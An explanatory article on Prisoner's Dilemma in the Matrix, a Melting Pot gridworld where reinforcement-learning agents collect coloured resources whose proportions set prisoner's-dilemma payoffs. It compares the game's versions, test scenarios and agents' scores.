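# Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: a gridworld social dilemma from Melting Pot

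## From a two-choice game to a game played on a grid

Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix is a small video-game world where artificial agents learn by trial and error whether to cooperate with one another. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as part of Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games from the AI laboratory DeepMind. In the original version, eight players walk around a grid and pick up green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits another with a beam, both receive rewards that depend on what the two are carrying. The rewards follow the prisoner's dilemma, a two-choice game that theorists have studied since 1950. Researchers have used this world to test how agents cope with strangers, and a reduced version of it to study agents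 that influence how others learn.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

In the usual story, a prosecutor offers the same deal to two accomplices held in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both serve a token sentence on a lesser charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story to explain a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had tried out on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation.

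Silence is the cooperative move and confession is defection. Melting Pot uses the following payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The row player therefore does better by defecting whatever the column player does, and the column player faces the same payoffs. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

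A table like this, with one simultaneous choice per player, is a matrix game. It is also a social dilemma, because each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone acts that way. With these numbers, switching from defection to cooperation always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

When the game is repeated, the reasoning changes because a player can respond to its partner's earlier moves. One simple rule, called tit-for-tat, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the partner's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 13 points (4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine), while always cooperating earns 30. Tit-for-tat won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held for the repeated game. The second had 63 entrants, all of whom had seen the results of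 the first. Tit-for-tat is not the best rule against every partner, however. Against a partner that ignores past moves, for instance, a player does best by always defecting.

The outcome also depends on whether the players know when the game will end. If both know that round ten is the last, neither can punish a defection in it, so both defect. Since they will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, needs a known last round. If instead each round is followed by another with probability *w*, then against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − *w*) on average and steady defection earns 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*), so cooperation earns more when *w* exceeds one third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real people play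 long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, until the last few rounds.

### Why simple learners defect

Agents in the grid game start without the payoff table and learn it, or learn to act as if they knew it, through reinforcement learning. An agent acts and receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, so that whatever led to more reward becomes more likely. The policy is usually a neural network, and it improves over many episodes, each a complete play of the game from reset to end. Agents in grid games normally have only partial observation, meaning that they see a window around themselves and have to act without knowing what is happening on the rest of the map.

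When two agents learn in the same world, each one's environment changes as the other improves. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, describe a naive learner, which updates its policy in whatever direction would earn it more reward if the other agent's policy stayed fixed. They ran pairs of naive learners 50 times on an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma that paid −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. The pairs ended up averaging −1.98 per round. Each policy had a separate probability of cooperating after every possible outcome of the previous round, so it could have represented tit-for-tat, but most pairs did not learn it.

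*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) shows why it is hard to find. Its players have only two traits: the probability of cooperating after the partner has cooperated, and the probability of cooperating after the partner has defected. The difference between these, *r*, measures how strongly a player's behaviour depends on its partner's. If one more unit of cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the partner's by *b*, the partner's response brings back *b* × *r*, where *r* is the partner's. Cooperating more therefore raises a player's payoff only if the partner's *r* is above *c*/*b*. For the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 that threshold is one third, the same figure as for the chance of another round. Players with random traits have an *r* of zero on average, which is too little reciprocity to make cooperation worthwhile, so learning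 pushes them all towards defection before reciprocity can form.

Naive learners have a strong tendency toward mutual defection, but they can sometimes learn to cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners, each playing all the others. When all of them shared one learning rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied widely, it reached generous tit-for-tat, which almost always returns cooperation and forgives some defections. The willingness to forgive collapsed early in both populations, but where rates varied, the slow learners still had much of their initial reciprocity, which gave the others higher payoffs for cooperating. These learners adjust only two numbers, using exact gradients, so the result may not carry over to neural networks learning from pixels in grid worlds. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) similarly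 states that independent learning often drives agents to mutual defection unless someone modifies the rewards or incentives.

### Cooperation as a way of behaving

So far, cooperating has meant making one move. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued that cooperating in real social dilemmas usually takes many actions over time, and that "cooperative" describes the policy behind those actions rather than any one of them. Reducing cooperation to one move, as matrix games do, leaves out other features of real dilemmas. People can cooperate more or less. They decide only roughly at the same time, so one may see what the other has begun to do and respond. They also know only part of what is happening around them.

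The sequential social dilemma was their replacement. It keeps the conflict of interest but lets the payoffs arise from play. One starts with a game that has states, movements and rewards, and picks out two separate sets of policies, one as cooperative and one as defecting. Playing these against each other in all four combinations and averaging the long-run rewards fills in a two-by-two table. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, for some starting state, that table passes the tests for an ordinary one:

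- Mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection, more than cooperating with a defector, and more than an even chance of exploiting or suffering exploitation.
- There is a motive to defect. It can be greed, when exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one, or fear, when mutual defection pays more than cooperating with a defector. The prisoner's dilemma has both.

They tried this on two games. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each and carry a beam that removes the other player for a while after two hits. Firing the beam earns no points. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and rarely where apples were plentiful or removal was short. The researchers then treated the peaceful policies as cooperators and the aggressive ones as defectors, and most of the dilemmas they found were prisoner's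 dilemmas. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are nearby when one of them catches it. Some settings of that game also produced a prisoner's dilemma.

Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, although the two might look like the same game from their payoff tables alone. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of aiming at a moving rival in Gathering, which serves defection, and of hunting together in Wolfpack, which serves cooperation. The case for sequential dilemmas depends heavily on this reversal because, as they concede, a more realistic model would not be worth the trouble if it led to the same conclusions as a simple one.

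Labelling policies as cooperators or defectors is more open to doubt. Cooperativeness comes in degrees, so the researcher must choose a measure of it, such as how often an agent fires, and then set cut-offs, which leave some policies in neither group. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of sequential social dilemmas, instead uses agents that learned from a common reward as cooperators and agents that learned from their own rewards as defectors.

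### Rock, paper, scissors on a map

The "in the Matrix" games avoid the labelling problem by writing the payoff table into the rules. Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced this approach in *Options as Responses* to study whether agents could handle opponents they had never met, rather than to study cooperation. They needed a game with several strategies, none of them best against all the others. Rock-paper-scissors fits, except that a player carries out a strategy in an instant, so they turned it into a game played on a map, called Running With Scissors.

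In Running With Scissors, two players move on a 13-by-21 grid, each seeing only a 4-by-4 patch, and collect rocks, papers and scissors by walking over them. To play "rock", an agent must collect rocks, leave the other resources alone and then tag its opponent. The tag ends the episode, and the standard rock-paper-scissors table, applied to the two inventories (the counts of what each player holds), determines the reward. Neither player sees the other's inventory, but an agent can scout the map for missing resources, which the opponent has probably taken. *DeepMind Lab2D* (2020), which uses the game as its worked example, points out that this allows feints that the matrix game could not easily capture. For example, a player might gather a few rocks in plain view and then go for scissors.

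An agent in this world must learn both which strategy to choose and how to carry it out, and it cannot tell from a bad result which of the two went wrong. Vezhnevets and colleagues found that conventional learning agents failed to generalise to unfamiliar opponents, while an agent they designed to learn the two separately succeeded. They also built a larger version, RPS Arena, with five players and resources that grow back, where a tag produces rewards but does not end play.

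### The matrix family and Melting Pot

Replacing the rock-paper-scissors payoff table turns the same collecting and tagging into a different game, and Leibo and colleagues used this in 2021 to make a family of games. In Stag Hunt in the Matrix, two players who both choose stag get 4 each, a player who chooses it alone gets nothing, and a player who chooses hare gets 2 either way. In Chicken in the Matrix, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In Pure Coordination in the Matrix, the players only have to choose the same colour. Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix uses the 3, 0, 4, 1 table, which the 2017 paper on sequential dilemmas had already used as its textbook example.

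Running With Scissors is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. The new payoff table makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players can both do well or both do badly. With eight players on the map, each must also decide whom to approach.

Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix has most of what the 2017 paper found missing from matrix games. Cooperating takes time, an inventory can be mostly green or only slightly so, and a player may see what another is collecting and react. But as in a plain matrix game, the two choices take nearly the same skills, here gathering green or gathering red. The game is therefore poorly suited to showing the effect that separated Gathering from Wolfpack, where cooperating and defecting were not equally hard to learn.

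Melting Pot's term for such a world is a "substrate", which means the map, the objects and the rules, without the players. Agents may train in a substrate for as long as their designers like, and are then tested there with pre-trained agents they have not met before. The suite exists because agents that only ever play with each other can become so used to one another's habits that a good training score is weak evidence of how they would treat anybody else. When Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) announced the suite in *Melting Pot*, they gave self-driving cars as an example of a social dilemma. Every car has a reason to hurry its own passenger along, and the competition can leave all of them in a traffic jam. A manufacturer also cannot know in advance which other cars and drivers will be on the road.

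The collection began with 21 substrates. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 and split Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix into an Arena version for a larger group and a Repeated version for two players.

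## How resources become payoffs, and how the versions differ

### One round of the 2021 game

The eight players of the 2021 game share a map for 1,000 steps. Each sees 11 by 11 cells, covering nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side. The agent receives this view as an image of 88 by 88 pixels, so it has to learn to recognise resources and other players before it can do much with them. On each step, an agent can walk forwards, backwards or sideways, turn left or right, or fire a beam.

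As in Running With Scissors, players see their own inventories but not each other's. Leibo and colleagues therefore list deception, along with reciprocity and trust, among the things the game may call for.

After a beam hits and both players receive their rewards, the player with the smaller reward leaves the game for 200 steps and returns with an empty inventory. If the rewards are equal, the player hit by the beam leaves. The remaining player keeps its inventory and can go straight on to the next meeting. The players' absences tend to synchronize, and Leibo and colleagues describe about four rounds per episode, each beginning when the players return at around the same time.

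### From inventory to reward

The game treats an inventory as a mixed strategy, a choice spread over several options in fixed proportions. If ρ_i is the number of resources of type *i* that a player holds, the weight of option *i* is its share of the inventory:

v_i = ρ_i / Σ_j ρ_j

The shooter counts as the row player and the target as the column player. The row player's reward is

r_row = v_rowᵀ A_row v_col

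where A_row is the payoff table [[3, 0], [4, 1]], with cooperation in the first row and column. In words, one multiplies each of the four payoffs by the chance that two such mixed strategies would produce it, and adds up the results. The target's reward follows the same rule with the table turned round, so firing first makes no difference to the payment itself. Nor does luck, because both players receive the average payoff instead of one outcome drawn at random.

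Suppose player A holds 1 green and 3 red resources, and player B holds 3 green and 1 red. A's weights are ¼ for cooperation and ¾ for defection, and B's are the reverse.

| Outcome | Weight | Pays A | Pays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | ¼ × ¾ = 3/16 | 3 | 3 |
| A cooperates, B defects | ¼ × ¼ = 1/16 | 0 | 4 |
| A defects, B cooperates | ¾ × ¾ = 9/16 | 4 | 0 |
| Both defect | ¾ × ¼ = 3/16 | 1 | 1 |
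| **Weighted total** | | **3** | **1** |

For this payoff table the rule has a much shorter form. Let *p* be a player's own cooperate share and *q* its partner's. The reward is then 3*pq* + 4(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which simplifies to

*r* = 1 − *p* + 3*q*

Going from all red to all green therefore lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, just as in the matrix game, but players can also cooperate partially. Going a tenth of the way lowers the player's payoff by 0.1 and raises its partner's by 0.3.

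Only the proportions of resources in a player's inventory affect the payoff. A player holding one green resource and nothing else cooperates as fully as a player holding ten, although the player with ten will find it harder to switch strategies. The formula is undefined for an empty inventory because it would divide by zero. Later versions avoid this by requiring players to collect a resource before they can interact.

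A player cannot see its partner's inventory before they interact, but it can infer the partner's mix from the reward afterwards. Rearranging the short formula gives *q* = (*r* − 1 + *p*)/3, so player A, with a reward of 3 and a cooperate share of ¼, could calculate that B's share was ¾. However, an agent can do this only if it receives its past rewards as an input, and Leibo and colleagues define a policy as depending only on past observations and actions.

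### Why removing the lower earner favours defection

Under the payoff table, a player gains 1 per interaction by defecting. The removal rule adds a second incentive to defect, because it removes the lower earner. A's reward minus B's is 4(*q* − *p*), where *p* is A's cooperate share and *q* is B's. Whenever these shares differ, the more cooperative player earns less and sits out a fifth of the episode.

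If two players with ten green resources each interact, they earn 3 apiece, and the one who fired stays in the game. If one of them had instead collected nine green and one red, it would earn 3.1 to its partner's 2.7, and it would stay no matter who fired. The red resource raises its immediate payoff by only 0.1, but guaranteeing that it stays can be worth more. Let *V* be what a player can expect to earn over the next 200 steps by staying, and suppose that either player is equally likely to fire first. With equal inventories, each player expects 3 + *V*/2, while a player with one red resource expects 3.1 + *V*. If staying means just one more meeting with a full cooperator, *V* is about 3, and the red resource adds 1.6 in total.

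The partner can reason in the same way, so each player has a reason to carry a slightly redder inventory than the other. This incentive stops only at an all-red inventory, because no partner can have a redder one. If both inventories are all red, the players tie and the target leaves, so both also have a reason to shoot first.

Removal also means that the remaining players increasingly meet defectors, since each interaction removes the greener player. Only one player leaves at a time, so eight players can have at most seven interactions before the last one has to wait for somebody to return. A full defector that met seven full cooperators in turn would collect 28 points, while each cooperator would get nothing and be removed.

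The winner keeps its inventory, which adds to the problem. A player that wins with six red resources must find six green ones just to reach an even mix, so it cannot quickly return a partner's cooperation. The 2021 rules empty the winner's inventory too in Stag Hunt in the Matrix and the coordination games, but not in Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix. The removal rule suits rock-paper-scissors, where the lower earner has lost, but here it can remove a player that has just cooperated successfully and earned 3.

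An agent that defects in the 2021 game may therefore be responding to the removal rule as much as to the prisoner's dilemma.

### Four versions compared

Melting Pot 2.0 changed the payoffs, the starting inventory and the removal rule in both the Arena and Repeated forms. *The Matrix* documents a 2026 port of the Repeated form to PettingZoo, a common programming interface for multi-agent environments, and gives further details of how that version runs.

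Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) used a smaller two-player version in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. They built it in Pax, their own software library, to train an agent called Shaper quickly enough. A dash in the table marks a size missing from the written rules.

| | 2021 game | Arena (2.0) | Repeated (2.0) | Shaper's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Players** | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
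| **Map** | – | – | 23 × 15, inner walls | 8 × 8, no inner walls |
| **Payoffs** | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 3, 0, 5, 1 | 3, 0, 5, 1 | A prisoner's dilemma; the paper gives no figures |
| **Starting inventory** | Empty | One of each | One of each | Empty |
| **After an interaction** | Lower earner leaves for 200 steps and loses its inventory; the other keeps its own | Both leave for 50 steps; both inventories reset | Both leave for 5 steps; both inventories reset | Both freeze for 5 steps, then restart elsewhere with empty inventories |
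| **Episode length** | 1,000 steps | At least 1,000 steps, then a random end | At least 1,000 steps, then a random end | 128 steps |
| **Observation** | Pixels, 11 × 11 cells | Pixels, 11 × 11 cells | Pixels, 5 × 5 cells in the port | Grid contents, limited view |

The payoffs are in the order used earlier: mutual cooperation, cooperating with a defector, defecting against a cooperator, and mutual defection.

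### A higher temptation and a mixed start

Melting Pot 2.0 raises the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 4 to 5. With the table [[3, 0], [5, 1]], the short formula becomes

*r* = 1 − *p* + 4*q* − *pq*

With the extra term, the amount a player loses by cooperating depends on the partner. Against a full defector, switching from all red to all green lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4. Against a full cooperator, it lowers the player's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3.

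This changes how responsive a partner must be before cooperating more raises a player's payoff. Wolfe and Plotkin's threshold is one third for every pair of players in the 2021 game. Under the new table, the threshold for small changes in cooperation is one quarter between two defectors, so cooperation needs slightly less reciprocity to start than in the 2021 game. The threshold rises to two thirds between two cooperators, which is twice the reciprocity previously needed to sustain cooperation.

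The starting inventory has the opposite effect, ruling out the pure strategies that a player can reach with a single resource in the 2021 game. Each player begins with one green and one red resource and cannot discard either. After collecting *n* red resources and no green ones, a player still has a cooperate share of 1/(*n* + 2), which is one third after one red resource and one seventh after five. A player who collects only green resources likewise stays below a cooperate share of 100%.

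The inventories in the worked example arise in this version as soon as A has picked up two red resources and B two green ones. They now earn 3.56 and 1.06. More generally, the players' rewards depend on how much they collect before they meet:

| Each player collects | Both collect green | Both collect red | One collects red, the other green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 resource | 2.56 each | 1.89 each | 3.11 and 1.44 |
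| 5 resources | 2.84 each | 1.41 each | 4.16 and 0.59 |
| The limit, never reached | 3 each | 1 each | 5 and 0 |

Every row is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a mild one when inventories are small. Two cooperators earn only about a third more than two defectors after collecting one resource each, but twice as much after collecting five each. Collecting takes time, so players must weigh a stronger commitment against more frequent meetings. Two defectors have an added reason to meet early, because they earn less per meeting the more red they gather.

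In the port, players cannot interact until both have collected at least one resource since the last interaction. Without that condition, two players could fire as soon as they appeared and earn 2.25 each from their starting pairs, which is more than two committed defectors would get.

### Starting again after each meeting

In both 2.0 forms, an interaction removes both players from the map and resets both inventories. The more cooperative player no longer suffers a penalty beyond its lower reward, so the undercutting incentive of the 2021 game disappears. A defector also can't carry its red stock into the next interaction. *The Matrix* states this rule for the Repeated form, but its passage on bad outcomes says that the lower earner leaves. That statement matches the 2021 rule and appears to be left over from it.

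The length of the absence still matters because it limits how often players can meet. In Arena, a player is away for 50 steps after every interaction, which limits it to about 20 meetings in the first 1,000 steps, so a poor choice of partner uses up one of few meetings. In Repeated, the absence is 5 steps, and trained agents usually have more than 50 interactions per episode, always with the same partner, so they have ample opportunity to respond to each other's behaviour.

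The port also makes it easier for an agent to learn what its partner held in an interaction. Besides the image and its own inventory, each agent receives both inventories from the interaction, so it does not have to infer its partner's from the reward. But the agent sees only 5 by 5 cells of the map, compared with 11 by 11 in the 2021 game, which makes it harder to watch what a partner collects.

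Resources grow back in the port. Ten frames after a player takes one, it starts to have a 2% chance of returning each frame, so the average wait is about 60 frames. If every player is off the map at once, all missing resources return immediately. With only two players, that happens after every interaction, so each meeting starts from a full map. Players can destroy a resource by hitting it three times with the beam. *The Matrix* mentions a bad equilibrium in which both players keep destroying resources and neither becomes ready to interact. Destroying only the red resources could in principle limit a partner's ability to defect.

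The random ending makes backward induction harder to apply. After step 1,000, an episode in either 2.0 form has a 10% chance of ending every 100 steps, which gives an average length of about 2,000 steps. The port cuts off any episode that reaches 5,000. If a pair meets every 40 steps, the chance that another meeting follows is about 96% even after step 1,000. Under the new payoffs, cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat only if that chance exceeds two thirds; below that, a player gains by alternating between defection and cooperation. The 2021 game always stops at step 1,000, so an agent that could keep track of time might learn to defect near the end.

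*Real Matrix*, from the same developers as the port, is the bare matrix game, in which the two players choose once per step, for 100 steps by default. Running the same learning algorithm in both games would help show whether a failure to cooperate comes from the payoffs or from the difficulty of seeing, moving and collecting.

### The reduced game built for Shaper

Khan and colleagues kept the collecting, the beam and the link between inventory and strategy, but shrank the map from the Repeated form's 345 cells to 64, the largest size on which they could train their agents with the computing power they had. They also left out the inner walls. Agents receive the contents of the cells they can see instead of an image, so they don't have to learn to recognise objects from pixels.

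According to Khan and colleagues, Melting Pot puts the resources in fixed places. Their version makes the game less predictable by moving them at the start of every episode. They were concerned that agents without memory can solve even large, partially visible worlds if too little varies, and they found signs of this in their own game. Within an episode, the resources return to the same places after each interaction, so an agent that remembers where the red ones were can go back for them.

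Khan and colleagues start players with no resources to make pure cooperation and pure defection easier. Once a player picks up its first resource, its colour changes to show that it is ready to interact. If that resource is red, the player is a full defector, whereas in the Repeated form it would still be one-third cooperative. In one episode they illustrate, a player with two green and two red resources meets a player with one of each. Both have a cooperate share of one half, so they earn the same even though the first player holds more resources.

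After an interaction, the players stand still for five steps and see each other's inventories, then reappear in new positions. As in the 2.0 forms, neither player gains an advantage from the other's absence. The paper's payoffs for its ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma range from −3 to 0, but agents in the grid game earn positive totals, so the grid game must use different payoffs.

Because of these differences, scores from Shaper's version and Melting Pot's cannot be compared directly. Leibo and colleagues point out that a policy does not transfer between substrates with different observations or actions, so agents trained on one version cannot be used on the other. Running Shaper on Melting Pot's tests would first require retraining it on Melting Pot's map, from pixels.

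## How agents are tested in the game, and how they score

### The test protocol

Melting Pot puts almost no limits on training. Designers may train agents in the substrate for as long as they like, use any algorithm, and even show agents one another's rewards and observations. Agents don't get this extra information in the tests, so a policy that depends on it will do badly. After training, the agents' policies are fixed, though an agent with a memory can still react to what happens within an episode. The trained agents become the focal population and play in scenarios, each of which combines the substrate with a background population of pre-trained agents they have never met.

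The score for a scenario is the focal agents' average return, where a return is the total reward that one player collects in an episode. With *m* focal players, it is

score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_m) / m

averaged over many episodes. Rewards that go to background players do not count.

Leibo and colleagues sort the tests by whether focal or background players are in the majority. In visitor mode, background players outnumber focal ones, and the focal players have to cope with how the others already play. Resident mode puts focal players in the majority and tests whether their way of playing together still works with a few strangers present. A universalization test has no background players. Copies of one focal agent fill every place, to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

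The background agents, or bots, were also trained with reinforcement learning. To get a particular behaviour, Leibo and colleagues rewarded bots for chosen events in the game instead of its normal payoffs. For more complex behaviour, they trained a network to pursue several goals on command and wrote a short script to switch between them when a certain event occurred. They watched each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and rejected those that did not behave as intended.

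### The tests of 2021

The 2021 game has six scenarios and a universalization test. Each player keeps one colour throughout an episode, so agents can in principle remember who did what.

- **Visiting cooperators.** One focal agent joins seven bots that collect mostly green resources whatever happens. It earns most by defecting.
- **Hosting cooperators.** Two such bots join six focal agents, which do best if they defect against the bots but not against each other.
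- **Hosting defectors.** Two bots that collect mostly red join six focal agents, which should avoid them and cooperate among themselves.
- **Gullible bots.** Four focal agents meet four bots that seek out partners they have seen collecting green. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the focal agents should pretend to be defectors, so that the bots leave them alone to cooperate with each other.
- **Grim reciprocators, two strikes.** One focal agent joins seven bots that cooperate until partners have defected against them twice. They then defect against everybody for the rest of the episode.
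- **Grim reciprocators, one strike.** These bots turn after a single defection.
- **Universalization.** Eight copies of one focal agent play together.

Leibo and colleagues trained three kinds of agent. A3C was a well-established general method, V-MPO was a newer one that had done very well in single-agent tasks, and OPRE was designed by Vezhnevets and colleagues for unfamiliar opponents. Each had a selfish version, which learned from its own reward, and a prosocial version, which learned from the group's average reward. For every design, eight agents trained together for a billion steps each.

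For comparison, the researchers scored a randomly acting agent and "exploiters", which were selfish A3C agents trained directly in the test scenario. The table gives the average return for A3C, OPRE and V-MPO, in that order.

| Test | Selfish | Prosocial | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own population, as in training | 7.1, 7.1, 7.3 | 20.0, 22.8, 18.6 | – | 0.9 |
| Visiting cooperators | 30.9, 28.2, 21.3 | 5.7, 5.5, 6.0 | 55.7 | 1.9 |
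| Hosting cooperators | 10.7, 10.8, 10.8 | 13.7, 11.9, 13.8 | 11.5 | 1.8 |
| Hosting defectors | 7.4, 7.3, 7.0 | 6.3, 6.6, 6.2 | 7.8 | 0.5 |
| Gullible bots | 8.2, 8.0, 7.4 | 3.2, 3.3, 3.4 | 10.1 | 0.4 |
| Grim, two strikes | 52.3, 46.8, 33.3 | 8.7, 7.5, 10.1 | 60.8 | 5.0 |
| Grim, one strike | 32.9, 30.5, 24.1 | 9.1, 7.9, 9.1 | 36.8 | 5.4 |
| Universalization | 7.1, 6.9, 7.2 | 19.1, 21.9, 18.3 | – | 0.9 |

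Each design had only one training run, so small differences mean little. The gap between selfish and prosocial agents is much larger, and in most rows it has the same direction for all three algorithms.

The scores in the first row are close to what the rules would give for pure strategies. An episode has about four rounds of up to seven interactions each, so it allows about 28 interactions, or seven per player, since each involves two players. Over seven interactions, a player would earn 7 points if everyone defected and 21 if everyone cooperated. The selfish populations therefore seem to have learned almost pure defection, and the prosocial ones almost pure cooperation.

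Whether defection raises the score depends on how many of the players are focal. A player that switches from full defection to full cooperation gives up 1 point per meeting and hands its partner 3. If it meets the other seven players at random, its partner is focal with probability (*m* − 1)/7, so the switch changes the focal players' total by

−1 + 3(*m* − 1)/7

per meeting. This is −1 for a lone visitor, about +1.1 for six residents and +2 for eight copies of the same agent. The sign changes between three and four focal players. Prosocial agents did in fact do worse as lone visitors and better in the universalization test and when hosting cooperators, where all three even beat the selfish exploiters.

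The calculation leaves out the removal of the lower earner, which is probably why it fails when defectors join the six residents. Each defector can remove one cooperator after another, and two defectors lowered the prosocial agents' average score from about 20 to about 6.

Removal may also explain why a prosocial visitor earned only about 6 points among seven cooperators, compared with about 20 at home. The bots occasionally pick up a red resource, which would make a visitor carrying only green the lower earner. If it had to leave after every meeting, it could have only about five meetings per episode, for at most 15 points. Green resources may also have run short. Agapiou and colleagues note this problem in the same test of the later Arena version, where so many players collect green at once that a cooperating visitor struggles to score well.

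### Why defecting against grim reciprocators paid

Selfish A3C, which had apparently learned to defect against everyone, earned 52.3 points from the two-strike grim reciprocators, while its prosocial variant earned 8.7. Leibo and colleagues had instead thought that a visitor to the grim reciprocators would probably do best by cooperating until near the end and defecting only when the bots had no time left to retaliate.

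The likely reason is that retaliation comes too late. Each two-strike bot changes its behaviour only after two defections, so a visitor could collect 4 points twice from each of the seven bots, or 56 points, before they all started defecting. With one-strike bots, the total would be 28. A3C's scores of 52.3 against two-strike bots and 32.9 against one-strike bots are close to these figures, and later meetings with defecting bots would still have added about 1 point each. The removal rule delays retaliation further, because an exploited bot is away for 200 steps and has to collect red resources when it returns. This explanation is inferred from the rules and the total scores, not from a record of the episodes.

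Once a bot starts retaliating, it defects against other bots as well as the visitor, and those bots then start defecting too. Much of the punishment for the visitor's defections therefore falls on players that had no part in them.

These results don't show that late defection would have failed. The prosocial agents are a poor test of it because they had no reason to defect at the end and earned little even from bots that never retaliate. The exploiter scored 60.8, so a somewhat better policy than A3C's existed, but we can't tell from the score alone whether that policy involved waiting to defect.

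Agents also seem to have earned more with the grim bots for reasons unrelated to reciprocity. A3C earned more from them than from unconditional cooperators, which should have been easier to exploit. Even the random agent earned 5.0 from the two-strike bots but only 1.9 from the unconditional cooperators. Perhaps the grim bots sought interactions more often.

### New tests and a different result in Melting Pot 2.0

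Agapiou and colleagues changed the tests along with the rules, dropping the gullible bots and the universalization test. In three of the six Arena scenarios, one focal agent joins seven bots of the same kind, which are unconditional cooperators, one-strike reciprocators or two-strike reciprocators. In another, three focal agents join five reciprocators that tolerate different numbers of defections. In the fifth scenario, one cooperator joins seven focal agents, and in the sixth, two defectors join six focal agents.

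The Repeated form has ten scenarios, each with a single partner:

| Partner | Scenarios | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates, always defects, or may be either | 3 | Defect, if one can be sure of the partner's type |
| Grim reciprocator with one or two strikes | 2 | Cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat, with or without occasional stray defections | 2 | Cooperate and forgive |
| Cooperates for a while, then defects | 1 | Cooperate until the partner stops |
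| Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat, with or without stray defections | 2 | Defect first, then cooperate |

The task is difficult because the focal agent isn't told which partner it has. Suppose that a pair meets 50 times and that both can play pure strategies. Against an unconditional cooperator, an agent that always defects scores 250 points, and one that always cooperates scores 150. Against a one-strike reciprocator, constant defection scores 5 points in the first meeting and 1 in each of the other 49, for a total of 54, while constant cooperation scores 150. If these were the only two possible partners, defecting from the start would score higher on average only if the probability of meeting the unconditional cooperator were about one half or more.

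If both players follow strict tit-for-tat, a single stray defection sets off a cycle in which they take turns exploiting each other. Each then averages 2.5 points per meeting instead of 3, until one of them forgives or strays again. The partners that defect until punished test whether an agent can persuade another to cooperate. An unconditional cooperator never persuades them, and an unconditional defector does but gains nothing from it.

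Agapiou and colleagues trained updated versions of the same three algorithms, with three runs each. They renamed A3C "ACB", for Actor-Critic Baseline. Across the whole suite, prosocial agents again did worse than selfish ones, but Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix was among the games in which they did best. In 2021, the opposite was true. Leibo and colleagues scaled the scores for each test from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. On that scale, selfish A3C averages about 0.72 over the seven tests in the table, and prosocial A3C about 0.46.

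The new rules may explain this. In Arena, both players leave for the same short time after each meeting, so a cooperator gets as many meetings as a defector. A cooperator earns 3*n* points over *n* meetings with one-strike reciprocators. A defector can earn 5 points once from each of the seven bots and 1 point in every other meeting, for a total of at most 28 + *n*, so cooperation earns more after more than 14 meetings. With two-strike reciprocators, the defector's maximum is 56 + *n*, and cooperation earns more after more than 28 meetings. An average episode has room for about 40. The mixed starting inventory weakens both strategies, but it barely changes these thresholds if players collect five resources before each meeting.

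This is calculated from the rules, and Agapiou and colleagues did not test it. They changed the payoffs, the scenarios and the agents' training at the same time, and any of these could have contributed to the reversal.

### The 2023 contest

The Arena form was one of four games in a public contest run by the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind. Entrants submitted a population of agents for each game. According to AIcrowd (2023), the platform that hosted the contest, a score of 0 in a scenario matched the worst Melting Pot 2.0 baseline and a score of 1 matched the best. The final ranking averaged the scores within each game and then across the four games.

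*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 600 people took part in the contest. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, six of them for the prisoner's dilemma, but the final ranking used 51 hidden ones. Of the 23 teams in the final evaluation, eight beat the best baseline overall.

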